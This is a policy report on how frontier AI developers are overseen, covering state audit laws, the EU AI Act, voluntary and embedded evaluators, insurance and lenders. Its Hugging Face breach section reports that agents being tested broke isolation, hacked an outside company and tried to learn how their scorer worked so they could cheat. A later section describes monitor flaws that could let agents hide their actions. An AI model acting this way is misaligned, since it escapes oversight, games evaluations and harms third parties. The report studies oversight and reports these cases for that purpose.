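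AB 1405 covers AI auditors more generally. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out covered audits, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone will be able to report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Under SB 813, the agency will also be able to suspend or terminate an IVO's status for reasons such as a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report.

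An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit. It also bars them from auditing a company if a financial or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor may therefore be free to seek a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

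California's SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate the auditor, while Illinois's SB 315 regulates the developer. SB 315 has no penalty for an auditor who invents a finding, and neither California law has a penalty for a developer that an IVO honestly reports to be careless. The state might not learn of the IVO's finding, because IVOs' yearly reports to the agency and the legislature must cover their methods, finances and governance, but not what they found at particular companies. The finding could still support a case under SB 53 if it reached the Attorney General and showed that the developer had broken its own framework.

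Developers might hire an IVO to help them in court. If somebody sues a developer over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes the fact that it was audited to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could use the audit to argue that it had been careful, and the court could disagree. But a plaintiff who obtained the audit report might use it to show that the developer knew about a problem and did nothing, so some developers may prefer not to be audited. Such a lawsuit would be a tort claim rather than public enforcement.

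### The executive order and the November recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom soon decided that this was too slow. On 18 September 2026 he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and agents that worked together to defeat security measures. The order brings forward the state's preparations for both laws, with a deadline earlier than either law's own. The order's dates come from Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

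| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the requirements and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 for the main work |
| Recommend further changes to state law | None | 16 November 2026 |

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but no IVO can exist until the agency has set the criteria and approved an applicant. The order also cannot change the date from which AB 1405 bans unregistered auditors, because the statute sets it.

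The order asked experts to consider much stronger rules. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists a requirement that developers place an IVO inside their laboratories for regular audits. Another proposal would have outsiders verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The experts also had to consider a wider definition of reportable incidents and an emergency "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would keep testing.

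Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. They would have the state, instead of the companies, set minimum safety standards, and would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

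The summary in Random Lengths News does not mention placing IVOs inside laboratories, so it is unclear whether the experts supported that idea. Verification at every stage would be difficult without regular access, but an IVO could have that access without keeping staff on site.

State standards would arguably matter more than where the auditors are located. In the second case in the table on biological weapons, the developer relied on a weak test but complied with its own framework. If the state had required a better test, the same finding would have revealed a violation. These are still proposals, though Newsom might call a special session of the legislature to consider them. Until a law passes, California's developers can decline an audit.

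### The European Union's power to test and fine

The European Union relies less on private auditors and gives more power to a public authority. Its AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, does not require developers to hire an outside auditor. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

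A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to let qualified outside evaluators test their most powerful models, unless a model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. They must include any evaluators' reports in the safety report they send to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

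The Commission can then demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, and require access to the source code. This could work much like a backcheck. If an evaluator chosen by the developer had reported that a model was safe, the Commission could send its own experts to repeat the tests. Unlike a check on a random 20 per cent of readings, this would require grounds, such as insufficient information from the developer or signs of a serious risk, but the developer still could not rule out a repeat test.

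Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As in Illinois, a bad report is not enough for a fine, and neither is breaking the code. The Commission has to find that the developer violated the AI Act intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a developer for supplying incorrect information or refusing access to a model. It can require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine the developer if it refuses. The Illinois Attorney General has no comparable power under SB 315.

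The AI Act therefore combines public inspection with public penalties, whereas Illinois relies on private auditors for much of the information behind its penalties. If the Commission regularly uses its powers, an outside evaluation may add less information than an audit in Illinois, but the evaluators will have more reason to be honest. If it rarely uses those powers, for instance because it has too few technical staff, the EU will depend on evaluators whom the developers choose and pay.

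### Enforcement so far and the threat of federal override

Only SB 53 and the EU rules could have led to penalties against developers by the end of 2026. SB 315 and the RAISE Act had not taken effect by then, and SB 813 and AB 1405 contain no penalties for developers. The first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away, so nobody knows yet how thorough they will be or whether the Attorney General will act on their findings.

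The federal government may try to stop the state laws before then. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). Trump argued that excessive state rules were holding back the industry. On 20 March 2026 the administration recommended that Congress give the federal government authority to override state regulation of AI, Tech Jack Solutions reports. Neither step cancels a state law, since that would take an act of Congress or a successful court challenge.

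If Congress passes a law of its own, SB 315 would let developers comply with the federal rules instead of the state's, provided that the federal rules require independent audits and the Illinois agency finds them at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rules would also violate SB 315, so Illinois could still seek a penalty.

No federal rule seemed close to qualifying in September 2026. Federal law did not require developers to report dangerous incidents at the time, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House later that month would probably not qualify either, because it is voluntary. The option to follow federal rules exists only while SB 315 remains in force. If Congress overrode state laws before 2028 without requiring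 audits itself, Illinois's audits might never begin.

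## What happens when outside evaluators of AI developers have no legal power behind them?

Developers of frontier AI models often fix problems that outside evaluators find, even when no law requires it. But the developers choose the evaluators, decide what they may examine and often control what they publish. The fixes documented in 2026 mostly concern faults that developers had their own reasons to repair.

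### How evaluation by agreement works

Outside evaluators usually work at the developer's invitation. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures what models can do and reviews developers' arguments that those models are safe. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, but it too relies on developers for access. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside testers such as METR and Apollo early and final versions of its o3 model, and granting early access to the UK institute and its American counterpart.

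Evaluators rarely get much time to test a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists two weeks for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, and eight days for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio to assess GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK institute received Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. If an evaluator finds a serious fault on the sixth day, the developer has to either rush a repair or delay the launch, and the evaluator cannot order a delay.

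Developers' control over what evaluators publish varies. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied the final model and its raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), but its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed in a wider May report on several companies, but had no editorial control.

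METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free access and computing credit, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, it has no fee to lose by reporting bad news. But it could lose its access, and then it could not test unreleased models.

After a bad test result, a developer might add safeguards, disclose the behaviour or postpone the release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The choice is generally the developer's. The developer may also have good reason to dispute the result, because tests often fail to predict how a model will behave in the real world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results hold outside the settings tested.

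### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, some of whom work for METR and Apollo, want outside auditors to check developers' safety claims using confidential information, and to examine the whole company as well as its models. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
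|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and verifies more claims directly | Not yet feasible |
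| AAL-4 | Verifies enough to rule out any materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that it monitors every AI agent working on its own systems. A first-level auditor might test the monitor with examples the company provides. A second-level auditor could also ask for internal records and interview the staff who handle the alerts. A fourth-level auditor would need some way to tell whether the company had falsified the records.

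Brundage and colleagues see several reasons a developer might accept an audit voluntarily. An audit could find faults before they cause expensive incidents, reassure business customers, help win government contracts and help show in a lawsuit that the developer had taken reasonable care. Audits could also give insurers the data they need to offer cover.

These incentives have gaps, some of which Brundage and colleagues point out. A careful developer that pays for an audit may be at a disadvantage against a careless competitor that makes the same safety claims without evidence. Some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether, and government contracts give developers a reason to be audited only if the government asks for an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors,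 like the one for US financial auditing, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

So even these advocates of private auditing do not expect it to replace regulation. They write that developers need meaningful standards to be audited against and strong incentives to comply with them.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist investigate.

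For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credit from OpenAI.

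They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could cheat. The test contributed to the behaviour because it included many tasks that the agents could not complete in the permitted way.

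OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, what they did and whether they tried to hide it. The agreement left out:

- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern;
- how the behaviour arose in training;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

The investigators also could not query the internal model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents. They had so much material and so little time that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that its summaries may have been too charitable and that they cannot rule out deliberate deception.

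OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, where a version of the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, argued that nobody should call such a report independent, since OpenAI could edit it and refuse access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data.

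The limits on scope seem more serious than the redactions. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important, except where the report noted a redaction, but they could not tell readers whether a similar incident was likely to happen again. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a broader proposal METR made in July, under which investigators of a serious incident would also examine how the agents' training and deployment had produced their motives.

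It is hard to attribute any particular change at OpenAI to the report, which came out on 26 August. According to the LessWrong comments, OpenAI announced on 28 July, a day before the agreement with the investigators, that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. The comments also mention an OpenAI post about a temporary slowdown, which included plans to monitor more of its models' reasoning. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the outside assessment informed its analysis, but the outsiders had no mandate to recommend fixes or check them.

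No authority appears to have penalised OpenAI for the breach as of early December. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The inquiry may eventually lead to penalties, but it is not a ruling on this breach.

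### Flaws that developers fixed and a criticism that changed little

In a separate exercise at OpenAI, findings were more closely linked to repairs. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards.

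However, the evaluators had not verified the patches. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed.

Anthropic had allowed a similar exercise earlier in the year. METR (2026) reports that it found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, some of which have since been patched. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and only some of METR's staff received even a redacted copy. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK government's institute and its American counterpart have also found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

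METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had less visible effect. In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) judged that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion about the danger from AI that automates research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, but METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

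METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took later changes into account and reached the same verdict. It covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview. There is no public sign that the criticism led Anthropic to delay a model or withdraw its conclusion, although it may have influenced later reports. But METR published its objections, so readers could judge Anthropic's argument for themselves.

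### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Both companies had begun to use these "embedded evaluators" by December, but on quite different terms. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and on Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical commentary that quotes OpenAI's announcement.

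| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own findings, with narrow redactions that it can publicly question |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, from which OpenAI may have confidential information removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
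| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has gone further towards keeping its promise. By mid-October, six METR staff had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, but Anthropic cannot veto their findings.

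UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners permanently in large banks. The access may be similar, but the authority behind it differs. A bank cannot choose its examiners, and they work for an agency that can penalise it, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

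Not every evaluator at Anthropic is as independent as METR. Anthropic already had a commercial partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and it is paying Accenture for evaluations by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo has a team of six for four months, while Transluce has six weeks, with a longer second assessment intended for early 2027. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader assessment.

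Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four projects includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which will be the main job of an auditor in Illinois. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

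Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the dismissals could discourage others from telling evaluators about problems, and the METR staff at Anthropic depend on such conversations.

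### The White House accord

More companies soon promised outside scrutiny. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to make sure the company corrects any problems.

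The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. It also does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore satisfy it with either a thorough investigation or a brief review by a friendly consultant.

By December the companies had agreed on deadlines but had not yet shown results. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aimed to have their board committees meet by the same date. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of its compliance with the accord, and Anthropic already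 had METR in its offices. The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

### Did developers act only on the findings that suited them?

The repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic count against the strictest version of the claim that private monitors need a regulator behind them. Evaluators who could not impose penalties found flaws, and the developers fixed at least some of them. The evaluators also saw transcripts and internal systems that no US inspector has a general right to demand. A law might even reduce this cooperation if it led developers to see every evaluator as a potential witness against them.

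But a developer has its own reasons to want a monitoring system that works. The repairs were probably much less disruptive than delaying a model, and they did not require the company to admit that its risk assessment was wrong. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report may have been harder to accept, and it had less visible effect. This suggests that developers act most readily on findings that serve their own interests, although one case is weak evidence of a pattern.

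Outsiders cannot measure how often developers ignore findings, because the fullest reports on the monitoring systems went only to the companies. A developer might fix nine flaws out of ten and mention only those nine, while one that fixed all ten could receive little credit because nobody outside can check.

Publication is the main penalty these evaluators have for meeting the deterrence condition. A damaging report may drive away a developer's customers, staff or investors if it is published, but does little harm if it stays confidential. The right to publish without approval may therefore matter more than laptops and office space. METR's arrangement at Anthropic protects that right much better than the review of OpenAI's monitoring did. But publicity may not be enough to make a developer act on a finding when doing so would cost billions, just as the chemical industry's concern for its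 reputation was apparently not enough to make its early self-policing effective.

Developers may also be cooperating partly because they expect regulation. The September pledges came during an intense public debate about whether to regulate AI, and the companies could offer outside evaluation as an alternative. If the prospect of a law helped produce the pledges, evaluators already have some informal public authority behind them, and developers may give them less access if that prospect fades.

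## Would insurers or lenders monitor frontier AI developers?

Insurers and lenders currently have little reason to check how safely frontier AI developers work. General insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI from their policies instead of inspecting the companies that build it. A lender would lose money if demand for AI fell or a government halted a developer, but most harm to outsiders would cost the lender nothing. Governments could give insurers more reason to monitor developers by requiring cover for catastrophes, as the United States did for nuclear power.

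### What an insurer could correct

Trout, who makes the most detailed case for insurance, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. The company did not fund the research, but it would presumably benefit if governments followed the advice.

Trout starts from an idealised case in which nobody has insurance, everyone is rational and well informed, and the courts make firms pay for harm as the law intends. Firms then spend the right amount on safety, so insurance can't improve their decisions and may make them careless. An insurer can reduce harm only if something has already distorted firms' decisions but not the insurer's. It also has to overcome the moral hazard it creates, which grows with the amount of cover.

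Trout finds that frontier AI developers underinvest most in preventing rare catastrophes that harm people other than their customers. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so developers compete to fix the problem. They gain much less by preventing a disaster that may never happen. They are also racing for market share, rivals can copy their safety research, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

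An invented example shows what insurance could do about overconfidence. A developer would have to pay $10 billion for a disaster that has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. A precaution that costs $30 million a year would halve the chance, so it is worth $50 million a year. But the founder thinks the risk is only a fifth as large, values the precaution at $10 million and rejects it. The insurer knows the true risk and charges a premium equal to the claims it expects.

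| Cover | What the founder expects to save if the insurer can see the precaution | What the founder expects to save if the insurer cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $10 million |
| $2 billion | $18 million | $8 million |
| $6 billion | $34 million | $4 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | 0 |

If the insurer can see whether the founder takes the precaution, $6 billion of cover is enough to persuade the founder to take it, but $2 billion is not. If the insurer can't see this, more cover only makes the founder less careful. The insurer could make the precaution a condition of cover. But with a $2 billion policy, this requirement would save the insurer $10 million in expected claims and cost its client $30 million, so a less demanding competitor could easily win the client.

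### Could developers pay for a catastrophe?

Trout had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main distortion, but the 2025 analysis found that it was not. It tested whether a developer could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed it by raising more money, but many start-ups could not.

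Anthropic's position has since improved enormously. It filed a prospectus for a public sale of shares on 26 October 2026, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But it has promised much of its future income to suppliers of computing power. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts these commitments at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. If a disaster drove away Anthropic's customers, the victims might have to compete with the company's suppliers for its remaining cash.

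The $20 billion test is also based on what insurers can pay, not on what a catastrophe might cost. If a catastrophe caused $500 billion in damage, Anthropic could not pay most of it, and a $20 billion policy would cover only 4 per cent. Trout's result therefore shows that ordinary insurance would add little to what the richest developers can pay, not that they could pay for the worst disasters.

A developer may also take too little care if it expects the government to rescue it. Trout thinks this is increasingly likely, because US administrations of both parties have come to see the industry as critical to the economy and national security. According to The New Republic, AI companies accounted for nearly three quarters of the 2026 gains in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, which would make it harder for a government to let one fail. Insurers could pay for some emergency relief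 but could not replace a large government rescue. The government might instead respond to a disaster with strict new rules, which would give developers more reason to avoid one.

Trout also expects developers to underinvest in their shared reputation. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 hurt the whole US nuclear industry, and an AI disaster could do the same to the AI industry. The developer whose carelessness caused it would bear only part of the harm. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Yet Mowshowitz concludes from the same document that Anthropic will not slow down unless its competitors do.

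The Hugging Face breach does not seem to have been an accident of this kind for investors. Three months later, estimates of Anthropic's value in its share sale ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to The New Republic. But nobody died in the breach, so investors' reaction is weak evidence of how they would respond to a catastrophe.

### When would insurance reduce the risk?

The table sets out the main conditions under which Trout expects insurers to prevent more harm than they encourage, and how far frontier AI meets them.

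| Condition | Why it matters | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and preferably strict liability | Otherwise an insurer may save more by helping its client avoid blame than by preventing harm | Unclear, with very few relevant court cases when Trout wrote |
| Large policies for a few clients | Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get much more attention | Few developers, but little cover for catastrophes |
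| A specialist insurer, or one that its clients own | It learns the industry's risks, and clients who own it share the savings from fewer accidents | Specialists exist, but mostly for smaller harms |
| Little competition between insurers | Rivals cannot copy the insurer's safety research or undercut its rules | No dominant insurer for catastrophes |
| Insurers have thought of the danger | They cannot price or ask about a risk they have overlooked | True of some dangers, but new ones may still appear |

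COVID-19 illustrates the last condition. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost a great deal of money. Trout therefore suggests that insurers look systematically for new threats from AI, even if they can't yet estimate how likely they are.

The environmental evidence supports Trout's emphasis on catastrophes less than it may seem to. Trout cites the Michigan study of fuel tanks as evidence that insurance works for catastrophic pollution, but elsewhere defines a catastrophe as a rare accident that costs more than $100 million. Fuel leaks were common and cost far less. The Michigan insurers' success is therefore evidence that insurance can reduce frequent, moderately expensive accidents, the kind Trout expects insurers to influence least.

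Many of the AI catastrophes people fear also involve crime, such as terrorists using a model to help make a biological weapon. Courts might hold the developer liable for weak safeguards, but the developer's insurer would have no influence over the terrorists. Trout acknowledges that insurers have struggled with similar problems in cyber insurance, where attackers change their methods and some insurers have helped clients keep damaging information out of court.

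### Exclusions and specialist cover

General insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for the US industry, introduced an exclusion for generative AI, according to *End Silent AI* by the law firm Fenwick. Insurers can add the exclusion to commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses when they injure people or damage property. Fenwick also reports that insurers exclude AI risks more often than they expressly cover them.

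Alana McMullin of the law firm Lathrop GPM told the trade publication Carrier Management (2026) that by July 2026 insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* describes broader "absolute" exclusions, which some insurers use to remove all cover if the use or development of AI is involved. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) points out that other policies may still pay for some losses, such as a data breach or a lawsuit from investors over exaggerated claims about AI. These accounts come from lawyers who advise on insurance, and they do not establish what share of policies now exclude AI.

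Even without the new exclusions, a catastrophe would be largely uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for each claim. Trout gives no totals for individual developers, but says their policies provide far less than $2 billion of cover for catastrophes. The largest companies can also insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent and has no independent reason to challenge the parent's decisions.

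Several companies offer AI insurance, including the start-ups Armilla AI and Testudo and the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re. Trout's employer advertises a standard for AI agents alongside its insurance. In 2025, however, these products covered only small and medium-sized harms to customers. An insurer covering such harms might check whether a customer-service agent invents refund policies, but it would have no reason to check how well the developer guards an unreleased model.

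Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI from their policies, and that frontier developers have explicit AI cover if they sell to the state. Trout and another of the paper's many authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. If governments allow the exclusions but require the cover, developers will have to find an insurer willing to examine them, or pay one enough to insure them without looking closely.

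### What nuclear insurance suggests

In the early days of nuclear power, US utilities were largely unwilling to build plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not provide it. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which clarified who was liable for an accident, required operators to hold insurance, and promised government support for losses above the insured amount. Insurers then formed a pool called American Nuclear Insurers.

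The pool employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants, and a poor result can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout cites a 1981 study that used premiums to estimate that insurers expected serious reactor damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review found that the insurers had been closer to the truth. But the 1981 study came out two years after Three Mile Island, so the accident may already have affected the premiums.

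Three Mile Island was insured, which suggests that insurance alone is not enough to prevent disasters. After the accident, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and advises their managers. They also founded a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspection results to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation.

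Even this system relies on a public authority, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke a plant's licence. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by passing damaging information to the commission. None of the US state laws on frontier AI requires developers to hold a licence, so a similar institute for AI would have no regulator with comparable power to turn to.

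Trout proposes compulsory insurance for the few frontier AI developers. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that was not its captive. Trout expects insurers to refuse to provide much more than $500 million each time, so the government would encourage developers to set up a mutual. If the developers failed to agree, the government would make insurers form a pool like the one that covers nuclear risks.

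Developers could probably afford the insurance. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If revenue continued at that pace, the premium would be about 0.6 per cent of the company's annual revenue.

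It is less certain that the insurance would make developers safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could judge how dangerous one AI company is compared with another. Trout agrees that this would be hard, but replies that insurers could set premiums by the size of a company's operations and require some well-known safeguards. A premium based only on size might discourage a developer from growing too fast, but it would not reward it for taking more care.

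A mutual might have better information, because developers could lend it their engineers. But these competing developers would also own the insurer meant to restrain them. The nuclear industry offers limited reassurance, because operators did not found their mutual until after Three Mile Island, even though the law had made them share the cost of one another's largest accidents since 1975.

Private regulation might also give the government less reason to develop its own expertise. Trout replies that private and public regulation can support each other, and that the threat of government intervention helps keep self-regulation effective. If so, a legislature that passed an insurance mandate would still need a regulator able to intervene. Trout also warns that a badly designed state guarantee for the largest losses creates severe moral hazard.

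### What lenders to AI companies have at stake

Anthropic does not seem to depend on banks the way many polluting companies do. It raised part of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz explains that this is mostly because the notes rose in value as the company did. Mowshowitz thinks the notes should already count as shares. If so, their holders probably care about growth much as shareholders do.

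Anthropic also relies on other companies for its computing power. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, under a deal that runs into 2029, according to Hindustan Times. If a data centre's owner borrowed to build it, the lender's loan is to the owner, and the AI developer is only the owner's customer.

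Suppose a bank has lent a data centre's owner 800, secured on the building and its chips, and the owner repays the loan from a developer's payments for computing. If the government halts that developer, the owner cannot repay, but the bank can sell the data centre to a competitor for 700. If it halts the whole industry, the data centre is worth only 300.

| Event | Chance per year | Bank's loss | Expected loss | Most that monitoring this developer could save |
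|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government halts this developer | 2% | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| The government halts the whole industry | 0.5% | 500 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The last figure assumes that five developers are equally likely to cause the industry-wide halt, so monitoring one of them can remove at most a fifth of that risk. Monitoring would therefore be worth at most 2.5 a year to the bank, out of an expected loss of 4.5. If the government could not halt developers, monitoring would be worth nothing to the bank unless damages could bankrupt the developer. A bank that lends against land also has to worry that pollution will ruin its collateral. Chips do not pose this problem, because they can still train a safe model after training a dangerous one.

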